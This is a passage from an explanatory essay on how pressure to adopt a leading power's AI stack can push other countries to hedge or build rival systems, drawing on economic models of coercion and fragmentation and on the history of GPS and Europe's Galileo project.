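# When pressure to adopt one country's AI leads others to build their own

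## What it means to adopt another country's AI

Most countries import their artificial intelligence (AI). When a hospital uses AI to transcribe doctors' notes, or a ministry drafts its letters with a chatbot, the model and the chips it runs on usually come from foreign companies. As of late 2026, American firms supply most of this technology, and Chinese firms are the main alternative. This makes the United States the leading power in AI, which economists call the hegemon. A hegemon's firms supply most of a technology, and its government can order them to stop.

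A leading power usually wants more foreign users and can press other countries to adopt its technology. The current US effort centres on the American AI Exports Program, which supports US companies selling AI abroad in bundles. Other states have to decide how much to rely on a supplier they do not control, much as they did with satellite navigation, payment networks, telecoms equipment and cloud computing. In those cases, some states adopted the leading power's system, and others funded a second one, often at great expense.

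### The layers of the AI stack

An AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) counts at least five: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A country that fears losing access can divide the stack slightly differently, into chips, data centres and cloud services, models, applications, and the standards that connect them. The division matters because suppliers keep much more control over customers after the sale in some layers than in others.

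AI chips are processors specialised for doing very many calculations at once. The American companies Nvidia, Google and Amazon design prominent examples, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory, and Epoch AI names only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as makers of the memory itself. A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can coerce its users, and the chip layer has chokepoints at several successive stages. China's Huawei sells an alternative, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

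A chip keeps working after delivery. Nvidia's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so and a foreign buyer cannot easily check. The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, but a clause quoted in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rules out reading it as a demand for kill switches. The supplier can still refuse the next order. That harms the buyer gradually, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held, a country shut out for three years would return to a market selling roughly sixteen times as much computing power each quarter.

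Most users rent AI computing instead of buying chips. They rent it from a cloud company, which owns the data centres and gives customers access over a network. Amazon held 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, with Oracle and China's Alibaba at 4% each, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Those shares cover cloud services of every kind. For AI computing alone, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic in Indiana, according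 to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

A cloud company can end its service by closing the customer's account, and locating the data centre in the customer's country offers only limited protection against this. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish data localisation, which is a rule about where data is kept, from data sovereignty, which is legal and practical control over the equipment and software that store and process it. A ministry may keep all its files in the country while a foreign company runs the machines. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends confidential computing, a method that lets a government use a foreign cloud without the cloud company seeing the data. This method does not oblige the company to keep providing the service.

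Models are the trained systems that produce text, code or images, and a supplier's control over a model depends on how the customer gets it. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all keep their best models closed. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers, but never hold a copy of the model. The developer can cut off one customer, or a whole country, within an hour. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own infrastructure (Microsoft, 2026), so they need no further permission from the developer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* reports that China's DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate the open-weight market. It adds that nobody can recall the weights after release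 and that users can easily remove the safety guardrails.

Future versions of free Chinese models may need a license from Beijing, and a country that plans to rely on them now has to allow for that. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology but would exempt access through APIs. A supplier can later switch off API access, so Beijing would be supervising only the form of export that a supplier cannot switch off. The proposal is not a ban. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within days, an account linked to Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

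Applications are the products people use, such as a coding assistant or a program that sorts tax returns. Local firms can build these more easily than chips, but an application that calls a foreign hosted model stops working if that model becomes unavailable. American developers are far ahead in sales of models and the products built on them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Standards are the shared formats and interfaces that let the other layers work together. A supplier cannot take back a published standard, though it can change a proprietary one. Firms whose products already fit a standard start with an advantage.

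### How a leading power presses for adoption

An invented country, Velmark, makes the kinds of pressure easier to tell apart. It has 30 million people, its own language, decent universities and no chip industry. Its government wants to use AI in the tax office and the hospitals.

The leading power may begin with an inducement, a form of pressure that makes adoption attractive through finance, priority access or diplomatic favour. Velmark receives an offer of a cheap loan for a data centre, early delivery of scarce chips and a discounted hosted model. The offer involves no threat and may be a good one. Challengers use inducements too. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, compares China's free open-weight models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese firms used to enter telecoms markets in poorer countries. In both cases, it argues, the customer gets an indispensable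 technology for almost nothing and then needs much else to make it work.

An exclusivity demand goes further by requiring the country to use one system and to drop or refuse its rivals. Velmark can have the loan if its ministries remove Chinese models and its telephone company cancels an order for Huawei chips. Accepting the American system would now mean giving up every other one, and Velmark would lose much of its bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

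Denial of access means cutting off users of a system, or threatening to. Suppose that five years later Velmark quarrels with the leading power over trade, and the leading power sends a note saying that the licence for the hosted model is under review. Velmark's tax office now depends on that model, so the threat alone may be enough. The same note would have meant little if Velmark had refused the original loan, because denial gets its force from the dependence that a successful inducement creates.

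### What a country can do in reply

Velmark can accept the other country's AI, which is the quickest way to get good AI and probably the cheapest for some years. If most states do the same, most will rely on one system, an outcome called consolidation. Governments use "AI sovereignty" to mean control over the AI they depend on. The Trump administration has argued that adopting another country's AI is the real meaning of AI sovereignty, which it defines as "owning and using best in class technology". CNAS quotes this definition and doubts that foreign governments will accept it.

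Velmark can also hedge by using two or more suppliers at once, so that none can cut it off completely. The tax office keeps its American hosted model and maintains an open-weight one on its own machines as a backup. According to a CNAS commentary (2026), many countries developing AI are already hedging against the chance that Washington will change the rules, restrict access or exploit their dependence. Hedging costs money, since staff must test and maintain a system they hope not to need. It also protects only the layers at which the suppliers differ. Velmark would lose both an American model and a Chinese model running on Amazon's cloud if Amazon closed the account.

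If Velmark moves entirely to another power's system, it escapes the leading power's reach but still depends on someone else. The Centre for Future Generations makes this objection to Europeans who would adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically. The objection is fair for updates, support and future releases, but weaker for a copy that Velmark has already downloaded and knows how to run.

The most ambitious response is a rival build, a system that can replace the leading power's. Velmark could hardly attempt one alone, though it might join its neighbours. Many government projects sound like rival builds. The Sovereign AI Index, which one of its co-authors describes in the consensusdrift post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and sorts them into computing, models and data. The count shows wide interest,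 but it is little evidence that the projects could replace the leading power's system. If Velmark trains a model in its own language on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre, it gains something useful but can still lose access to the chips and the data centre.

Hedging and building rival systems both lead towards diversification, in which states rely less on one system. It is unclear how much less reliant governments want to be, and they may not know themselves. Britain's AI minister has defined sovereignty as the state having "strategic leverage" to ensure access, which a good hedge might provide. In February 2026 delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, which would require building rival systems at nearly every layer. Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree across data, computing,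 models and cultural norms. Their view is closer than the declaration's to what governments can achieve.

### Why users gather on one system

Most users would probably not diversify much on their own, partly because of cost. Building the layers takes a very large upfront investment, and BIS notes that unit costs can fall as scale grows, so the supplier with the most customers can often charge the least.

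Network effects add to this. A system has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone's value comes entirely from the other people it can reach. AI models have weaker network effects, because a model can read Velmark's X-rays equally well whether or not any other country uses it. A popular system still brings indirect gains, because more programmers know it, more software is written to go with it, and Velmark's hospitals can hire people who have already solved the same problems elsewhere.

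A country that adopts another's AI also faces switching costs, the money, time and disruption involved in leaving. The tax office has tuned its instructions to one model, tested the results against thousands of old returns and trained its staff, and it would have to redo most of that work for a new model. Switching is harder lower in the stack. Engineers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, and moving it to another maker's chips can take substantial rewriting. Experience with telecoms suggests that such dependence can last a long time. According to Lawfare, Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position over a network it could no longer do without.

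Interoperability, the ability of separate systems to work together, weakens both effects. Without it, users have to pick one system, and most pick the one that others have picked. Many model suppliers already accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so programmers can sometimes switch an application to a different model by changing a few lines of code, although they still have to test it. The owner of the leading system has limited reason to make every layer interoperable, since competitors benefit when customers can leave easily. A bundle of chips, cloud and models from one group of companies is also convenient partly because the customer never has to make the pieces work with anything else.

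Low cost, a large user base and the difficulty of switching draw users to one AI system and keep them there, but also make it dangerous to depend on the system's owner. A leading power that exploits this dependence may therefore lock its users in or frighten them into paying for an alternative.

Singh and Sengupta give part of this trade-off a mathematical form. A government chooses a level of openness *O*, from 0 for self-sufficiency to 1 for full participation in foreign technology and networks. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of *pO*, which grows in a straight line. The government puts a weight of α on its own capacities and 1 − α on the benefits of openness, and λ measures how much it minds risk. It should open up until the next small step costs as much as it brings:

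(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*, which gives *O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

whenever the answer lies between 0 and 1. Take invented values of α = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and λ = 1. If a supplier's threats raise the marginal exposure cost *p* from 0.6 to 1, the best level of openness drops from 0.58 to 0.25.

The model captures why threats can drive customers away, but it omits most of what keeps them from leaving. It assumes that the benefits of a system don't depend on how many other countries use it, and that there are no switching costs. It also represents openness with a single variable, so it treats relying on one foreign supplier the same as relying on five, even though a country that spreads its reliance well is very open and not very exposed.

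The puzzle matters to people who hope that a few trusted frontier developers can keep AI safe, because pressing other countries to rely on those developers may instead lead them to fund new ones outside the developers' agreements.

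## Why dependence gives power, and how using that power can destroy it

When a small country trades with a large one, both gain, but the small one usually has more to lose if the trade stops. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of power on this difference in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger recount in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Hirschman rejected the view that trade must be politically harmless because it is voluntary. He thought a small country should avoid doing too much of its trade with any one great power.

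Countries also depend on each other through shared networks, such as the systems that banks use to pay one another. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how governments use global economic networks to coerce others, which they called "weaponized interdependence". In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) use a mathematical model to work out how far a government can push its targets before they leave the network.

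### What a leading power can demand

The basic model is about payment systems and similar financial services. Clayton and colleagues argue that the same reasoning holds for any technology that gets better or cheaper as more people use it, and they name AI as one case. The model has one leading power and many similar user countries, whose banks combine two services. The leading power's global service improves as banks anywhere use it more, while the home alternative improves only as domestic banks use it more. Banks can substitute one service for the other, but imperfectly.

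Events follow a fixed order. Every government first sets taxes and subsidies on its own banks' use of the two services, and it can't change them later. The leading power then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It demands a payment *T*, which may be money or a political concession, and it can also require the bank to use more of one service and less of the other. A bank that refuses loses the global service. A bank complies only if

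V(comply) − T ≥ V(refuse)

V(comply) is the bank's profit with access to both services, after it makes any changes the leading power demands in how it uses them. V(refuse) is its outside option, the profit it would make with the home alternative alone after refusing the demands and losing the leading power's system.

Suppose a bank in Velmark, the invented country of the previous section, would earn 100 with both the home AI service and the leading power's, and 70 with the home service alone. The leading power will demand the full difference of 30, because at any lower figure it could ask for more and the bank would still agree. The bank then keeps 70, the same as if it had refused. The leading power wants a wide gap between the two profits, because the gap is the most it can demand. Velmark cares only about V(refuse), the profit from refusing, since that is all its banks will keep.

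### Why the leading power wants too much integration

One way to widen the gap is to raise V(comply). When a bank uses the global service more, the service improves for all the others, but no bank counts that benefit when it decides how much to use. The leading power does count it, because it will collect the proceeds. It therefore encourages use as much as a subsidy of *p*ξ/(1 + ξ) would, where *p* is the price of the service and ξ measures the strength of its network effect. With ξ at 0.25, that is a fifth of the price. Clayton and colleagues show that a benevolent world government would choose the same subsidy, so this part of the pressure is useful to everyone.

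The leading power can also lower V(refuse), and here it parts company with the world government. The home alternative improves with use as well, so a world government would subsidise it by the same formula. The leading power instead demands something equivalent to a tax on the home service:

tax = *p* × ξ/(1 + ξ) × (x°/x − 1)

Here *p* and ξ refer to the home service, *x* is how much of it a complying bank uses, and *x*° is how much the bank would use after refusing. If the bank would use 50% more of the home service after refusing, and ξ is again 0.25, the leading power wants a tax of 10%, whereas a world government would give a subsidy of 20%. The home service stays small and low in quality, which makes refusing harder. Clayton and colleagues call the result hyper-globalisation. An exclusivity demand has the same effect on a country's outside option.

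A supplier can use low prices to make customers dependent before coercing them. An appendix to the paper models a leading power that sells an input and then asks its customers' governments for political concessions. The input costs 1 to make, and at the level of demand in this example an ordinary monopolist would charge 2. If the leading power values a concession exactly as much as the user loses by granting it, it charges 1. If it values the concession at three times that loss, it charges 0.50 and sells at a loss, because customers who rely heavily on the input will concede more to keep it. These prices assume that the users have not yet taxed the input in self-defence. Under that assumption, Velmark's cheap loan and discounted model could be the first stage of coercion even if the supplier loses money on both.

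### Why users defend themselves, and what it costs

Governments move first in the model, and they foresee all of this. Velmark's government knows that its banks will end up with V(refuse) whatever happens, so it tries to raise V(refuse). Payments that go through the foreign system do nothing to improve the home system. The government therefore subsidises the home system and taxes the foreign one.

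In the basic model, the best tax is infinite, which amounts to a ban (the paper's Proposition 4). Suppose a ban sends enough traffic through Velmark's own system to raise the banks' profits without foreign access from 70 to 80. The ban gives up a service that makes the banks worth 100, but they would have kept at most 70 of that, so the ban leaves them better off. Every other government reasons the same way, so each country ends up with its own system, and the leading power loses its users and the power that came from them.

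The outcome is wasteful. If the leading power could not make demands, governments would still subsidise their home systems, but they would leave the global system untaxed and their banks would use both. Velmark's banks would keep close to 100 instead of 80. Every user country would be better off, and the leading power would be no worse off, because it collects nothing in either case.

When one country defends itself, others also become more likely to do so. If Velmark taxes the global system, the leading power tries to offset the tax with a larger incentive, but with ξ at 0.25 it adds only 20 cents for each extra dollar of tax. Velmark's banks then use the system less, which makes it less useful to banks elsewhere and makes their home systems relatively more attractive. Each government protects itself and ignores the loss it imposes on its neighbours. *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation*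 (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

### How a leading power gains by limiting itself

Users leave because they expect the leading power to take everything. If it could commit in advance to taking only a fraction μ of V(comply), say 10%, each of Velmark's banks would keep 90 of its 100, more than the 80 it would get under a ban. The leading power would collect 10 from each bank instead of nothing.

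Proposition 5 of the paper proves the general result that, if μ is small enough, the leading power does better than it would without the commitment, and banks use both systems exactly as much as they would if coercion were impossible. μ must be above zero to bring in revenue, but too high a μ would bring back the bans. The proof requires a very large number of user countries and a global service good enough, for its price, to beat the home alternatives. Governments are still wary enough to tax the global service, but the leading power's incentive exactly cancels the tax. The commitment works because users now keep a share of V(comply), so they no longer want to destroy it.

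Clayton and colleagues interpret the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization as limiting the leading power in a way that benefits it, because the limits persuade other countries to stay in its network. Political scientists had made a similar argument before. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but it does not test whether the institutions had this effect.

The result also depends heavily on the promise being binding. In the model, the leading power cannot break it, but a real government could wait until Velmark had let its own system wither and then demand the full 30. Velmark should therefore give little weight to a friendly assurance, which the next administration can withdraw, and more to a rule that the leading power would harm itself by breaking.

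### How much a second supplier matters

A leading power's strength does not rise in a straight line with its market share. To measure this, Clayton and colleagues define power as log V(comply) − log V(refuse) before the leading power makes any demands. This is roughly the proportion of profit that a country's firms would lose with their access. They calculate it separately for finance and for all other goods and services, and add the two. In their simplified formula, each sector contributes

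[β/(1 − β)] × Ω × [1/(1 − ς)] × log[1 − R + R(1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1))]

Ω is the share of spending that goes to the sector, *R* is the part of that spending that goes to foreign suppliers, and ω is the leading power's share of the foreign supply. The elasticity σ measures how readily buyers switch between foreign suppliers, and ς measures how readily they switch between foreign and home suppliers. β describes returns to scale. At 0.8, a firm that doubles all its inputs raises its output by about 74%.

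For finance, the paper uses β = 0.8, σ = 1.78 and ς = 0.89. A country that spends 5% of its total on finance and buys 30% of that abroad is fairly open, since the average foreign share in 2019 was 17%. If the leading power controls 95% of the foreign supply, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05^(−0.141), or about 1.158. Its logarithm is 0.146, and multiplying by 4, 0.05 and 9.09 gives a power of 0.266. Other shares give the following results.

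| Leading power's share of foreign supply | Power (log points) | Profit lost with access |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.441 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.266 | 23% |
| 85% | 0.160 | 15% |
| 75% | 0.114 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.055 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.008 | 1% |

A fall from 95% to 85% removes two fifths of the leading power's hold, and a further fall to 75% removes less than half as much. The losses are also smaller than they look, because they are losses of profit. If profits make up a fifth of national income, as in one version of the model, losing 23% of them lowers that income by about 5%.

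Most of the power that the leading country loses disappears instead of passing to its rival. When the rival's share rises from 5% to 15% and the leading country's falls from 95% to 85%, the rival gains less than 0.01 log points of power, while the leading country loses 0.106. Velmark can therefore buy from the rival without falling under its control. Clayton and colleagues argue that even a supplier with 10% of the market can shield a medium-sized economy from much of the coercion, so American policymakers are wrong to take comfort, as they often do, in the small size of China's alternatives to the Western financial system.

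If that is right, hedging can achieve most of what building a rival is meant to achieve, provided that governments hedge in the right sectors. In a simplified form of the calculation, using average 2019 market shares, moving a dollar of spending away from finance supplied by America and its allies reduces their power about thirteen times as much as moving a dollar away from their other exports. A government that tried to reduce its dependence on everything at once would waste most of the money.

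### What the estimates for 2019 show

Clayton and colleagues applied the formula to trade data for 2019. Their American coalition consists of the United States, the euro area and 14 other economies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their Chinese coalition consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran. The figures below are in log points and apply if every member of a coalition joins in the threat.

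| Target | American coalition | of which finance | Chinese coalition | of which finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0.372 | 0.266 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| Singapore | 0.340 | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.032 |
| Mexico | 0.257 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Vietnam | 0.120 | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.001 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Brazil | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.012 | under 0.001 |
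| India | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The American coalition had more power over all of these countries. Much of that power came from finance, although finance is a small part of most countries' spending. China's power came almost entirely from goods. Large economies with many suppliers of their own, such as India and Brazil, were hard for either side to coerce.

America's power depended heavily on its allies. Acting alone, the United States had a power of 0.065 over the United Arab Emirates and 0.014 over Vietnam. China alone had 0.068 over Vietnam, nearly five times the American figure. An American threat is therefore much weaker than the table suggests if Europe, Japan and South Korea decline to join it. Allies matter for AI chips too, because the chokepoints described in the previous section are partly in Taiwan and South Korea.

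These numbers are better for comparing countries than for predicting what a cut-off would cost. The elasticities are uncertain, and the estimate of American financial power would be much smaller if σ for finance were 3 instead of 1.78. Statisticians also estimate many missing values in the data on financial services, and probably miss some of what China sells. The coalition's estimated financial power over Russia roughly halves after 2014, when Russia began preparing for more sanctions, but the paper calls the evidence that Russia reduced its dependence inconclusive.

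The estimates do not cover AI directly, because the trade data do not list it separately. Some evidence from a related industry fits the theory. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of government pressure. Chinese firms responded to American export controls on semiconductors by increasing their domestic research and development, while Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less to China. However, earnings calls record what executives choose to tell investors, and more research does not guarantee a usable alternative.

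### Where the prediction of full fragmentation fails

Most countries have not banned the dollar or American software, so the basic model overstates fragmentation. It does so mainly because it assumes that the leading power takes the whole gain from its service. A user that can bargain, or that merely expects the leading power to take less, keeps part of V(comply) and has a reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues' more general model predicts only a tendency towards fragmentation, with complete fragmentation as an extreme case.

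Dependence is not worth defending against if a user's purchases affect neither the productivity of any technology nor its price. In that case, a firm that loses its supplier will make the best of its remaining options, and no earlier tax or subsidy could have improved them. Defence is worthwhile only where using an alternative now makes it better or cheaper later. Chips and large models meet this condition because they have high fixed costs, but an application that local programmers could rewrite in a month probably does not.

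The model's treatment of time is a bigger problem. It assumes that after a cut-off, firms have time to rearrange all their purchases but their country does not have time to build a new system, which is meant to represent the medium run. Compared with what the formula implies, a ministry that loses its AI supplier would be much worse off in the first week and perhaps better off ten years later. The model also makes defence look too easy, because it assumes the home alternative improves as soon as banks use it. Velmark would have to use an inferior system for years before it became good, so it might reasonably prefer to stay dependent and hope its supplier doesn't exploit that.

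The formula also assumes that a country can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the current price. This is reasonable when a leading power cuts off one small country and the other suppliers have stock to sell, but it is doubtful for AI chips. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and Huawei cannot easily make more, so it protects Velmark less than its market share would suggest. If the leading power cut off several countries together, they would all bid for the same few chips.

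The model also makes threats too believable. It assumes each bank is so small that the leading power loses nothing by excluding one. Excluding a large country would cost the leading power's firms significant revenue, and the country knows this.

Inducements also work differently from threats. The 2026 paper is about a leading power that leaves countries worse off if they refuse. Earlier work by the same researchers studied one that leaves them better off if they comply, for instance by making agreements easier to enforce, and asks for something in return. According to a footnote in Clayton and colleagues, inducements generally cause less fragmentation, because a country that declines the offer keeps what it already had. A campaign of only generous offers could therefore attract many users without provoking a rival, though accepting an offer, as with Velmark's loan, creates dependence that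 a later threat can exploit.

### When a second power offers an alternative

A leading power that wants other countries to drop a rival's technology has to decide whether to press their firms or their governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the example of the United States pressing a small European country to abandon Huawei. Each firm that gives up Huawei's equipment makes it less attractive to the remaining firms, but firms ignore this effect when they decide, so they give in under less pressure than their government would. But the government can give orders to firms that the United States can't pressure directly, so Washington could threaten one industry to obtain a change in another.

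In this model, the leading power tends to target firms when the rival technology has strong economies of scale, and tends to target the government when it badly wants the rival technology gone. The comparison assumes that a government does nothing while a foreign power coerces its firms, though the paper acknowledges that the government might instead prepare its defences.

That analysis leaves out Huawei's home government. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) includes it as one of two powers that coerce the rest of the world and also trade with each other. Each power produces an input, such as advanced chips, and a finished technology, such as AI, made from both powers' inputs. Some countries can use only one power's technology, and the two powers compete over the countries that use both.

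Suppose that Velmark earns 100 from using American and Chinese AI together, 90 from American AI alone and 85 from Chinese AI alone. Losing the American system would cost it 15 and losing the Chinese one would cost it 10, so the United States can demand at most 15 and China at most 10, which would leave Velmark with 75. If the two systems instead did entirely different jobs, worth 60 and 40, each power could demand the full value of its own system, and Velmark would keep nothing. Having two suppliers helps only to the extent that one can do the other's work. Velmark would do better still if the second supplier made no demands. In the first case, it would keep 85 if only the United States used threats.

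This gives each power a reason to weaken the other's technology. When the United States sells chips to China, it earns money, but the chips also improve the Chinese AI that Velmark could turn to. Clayton and colleagues find that the powers tend to contain each other when their finished technologies are close substitutes. To contain its rival, a power restricts sales of its inputs to the rival and presses other countries to buy less of the rival's technology. When the technologies do different jobs, the powers tend to accommodate each other and concentrate on profit.

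Countries in the middle can benefit from this rivalry because the two powers' opposing demands partly cancel out. But export controls on chips make the rival's AI more expensive or worse, which tends to leave countries like Velmark with a poorer alternative and strengthen the controlling power's hold over them. So the number of chips China can buy may matter to Velmark even if it never plans to use a Chinese model.

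Other work from 2026 treats AI more directly. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) present a qualitative model of how countries gain or lose control over their AI. The points at which a country can strengthen itself or weaken an adversary include chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, so supplying a finished system is only one source of leverage. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models the international investment that AI requires and finds that losses from fragmentation grow faster than the geopolitical tension that causes them.

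The analysis so far does not cover a power that insists on exclusivity. In *The Great Game*, a power can press Velmark to buy less from its rival, but it cannot make its own offer depend on whether Velmark accepts the rival's. Clayton and colleagues exclude such offers to keep the mathematics manageable. If they were allowed, the United States could tell Velmark that keeping any Chinese system means losing the American one. Velmark would then have to choose between 90 and 85, because it could no longer earn 100 by hedging.

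## How fear of losing the signal produced rivals to GPS

The United States runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), lets foreign users receive the signal for free, and has not asked them to refuse other systems in return. Europe, China and India still spent heavily on their own systems to back up or replace GPS.

### What a free signal left in American hands

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the ground measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light, *c*, to get a distance. Its cheap clock is wrong by some unknown amount *b*, so the distance it measures to satellite *i* is

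ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + *cb*

The receiver has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites (European Space Agency, *The 30-year journey of European satellite navigation*, 2025). Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even tiny errors in the broadcast time matter.

Whoever runs the satellites can make positioning less accurate by adding small errors to the signal, and the US did this to civilian users until 2000. Its Selective Availability feature added an error that varied over time, which typically put users up to 100 metres from their true position. The armed forces had an encrypted signal without the error. After the US switched the feature off, civilian accuracy improved to between 10 and 20 metres.

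The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) credited the system's dominance to the policy of giving away both the signal and the technical details needed to build receivers. But the satellites still belonged to the US Department of Defense, and a receiver is useless without them. Users who paid nothing also had no contract. Nardon's *Galileo and GPS* (2002) pointed out that an airline that lost the signal could not claim compensation from the US government.

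Nardon thought the US was very unlikely to cut off GPS, because the satellites serve the whole Earth and turning them off would damage the American economy too. That was a good argument against a global shutdown but a weaker one against local denial, which the US announced in 2000 that it could carry out. European officials also pointed to a precedent. According to Agence Europe's *Commission rejects new US criticism of Galileo projects and denounces American attitude* (2002), the European Commission, the EU's executive, insisted that the US had interrupted signals during the 1991 Gulf War. This was a poor example, because the US military turned Selective Availability off during that war, when it was short of military receivers and many of its soldiers were carrying civilian ones.

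### Europe's reasons before the quarrel

European governments had little military interest in satellite navigation before the 1990s. Their interest came from civil aviation, where airlines and air traffic controllers wanted to replace expensive ground equipment. The European Commission made its first proposal in 1994 (Lembke 2001, *The Politics of Galileo*). Europe began with EGNOS, which corrects GPS signals and warns pilots of faults but cannot work without GPS. In 1999 the Commission proposed Galileo, an independent global system under civilian control, and ministers agreed to fund a study phase.

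Lembke reports that Washington ruled out joint ownership and control of GPS from the start. In 1995 an American expert panel told the government that wide acceptance of GPS would slow the development of alternatives, which the panel thought could be harder for the US military to counter in wartime. The panel knew that Europeans disliked depending on the Pentagon, but doubted that they could unite against GPS.

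European governments were divided over Galileo. France, Italy and Spain saw it as a strategic public service and wanted to commit early. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden wanted private companies to carry a clear share of the risk. The space industry wanted a large project, and everyone wanted part of the market in receivers and services, which American firms dominated. Hein, who represented Germany in the technical work, recalls in *Inside Galileo* that delegations arrived in Brussels with national wish lists and that many of the official economic forecasts were exaggerated. He considers only two of the motives sound: ending the GPS monopoly and gaining a place in a leading technology.

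Europe had reacted to dependence this way before. In the 1960s the US routinely offered to launch European satellites. Nardon writes that when the US made one launch conditional on the satellite not being a commercial venture, European governments decided to build their own rocket, Ariane.

### Why the US stopped degrading the signal

President Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000, six years before his administration's deadline. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited advice that the change would have minimal impact on national security. The military had shown that it could deny the signal in only one region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. A reporter at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) asked whether other countries' systems had prompted the decision. James Baker, who headed the government's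 weather and oceans agency, replied that they were "not really a driver".

Lewis (2004), then at a Washington think tank, argues in *Galileo and GPS* that the White House acted partly because it feared that the deliberate error made the US look like an unreliable supplier and encouraged other countries to build their own systems. This is compatible with the account based on regional denial, which explains why the Pentagon could agree to the change. The wish to keep foreign users helps explain why the White House did not wait until 2006.

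Selective Availability, the error the US deliberately added to civilian GPS signals, had also lost much of its use by the time the US turned it off. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) describes how a station at a precisely known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction, which cancelled it for anyone nearby with the right equipment. The Pentagon was also widely understood to have kept the right to bring the error back.

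Washington did not remove that doubt until September 2007, when it announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the US government's *Selective Availability*. This was closer to the binding self-restraint that keeps users from leaving in Clayton and colleagues' model, but Europe had approved Galileo more than five years earlier.

### The Wolfowitz letter and the European vote

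By late 2001 Galileo was in trouble, mostly over money. A PricewaterhouseCoopers study suggested that Galileo would cost the public sector €2.5 billion, according to European Sources Online. At a meeting at the end of November, Britain and the Netherlands confirmed their reluctance about the project and the Commission threatened to drop it, as Agence Europe's *Commission threatens to give up Galileo project* (2001) reported.

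AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes a letter, dated 1 December, that US deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz then wrote to the EU's defence ministers. Galileo was going to use some of the same radio spectrum as the M-code, a new military GPS signal. Wolfowitz warned that this would make it harder to keep GPS available in a crisis while denying navigation to an enemy. The US wanted to be able to jam Galileo if an enemy used it, and jamming a shared frequency would also block the M-code. Wolfowitz asked the ministers to keep Galileo out of that spectrum and to raise the matter with their transport colleagues, who were about to vote on funding. In the passages AFP quotes, he did not ask Europe to abandon Galileo, and he wrote that "acceptable solutions can be found".

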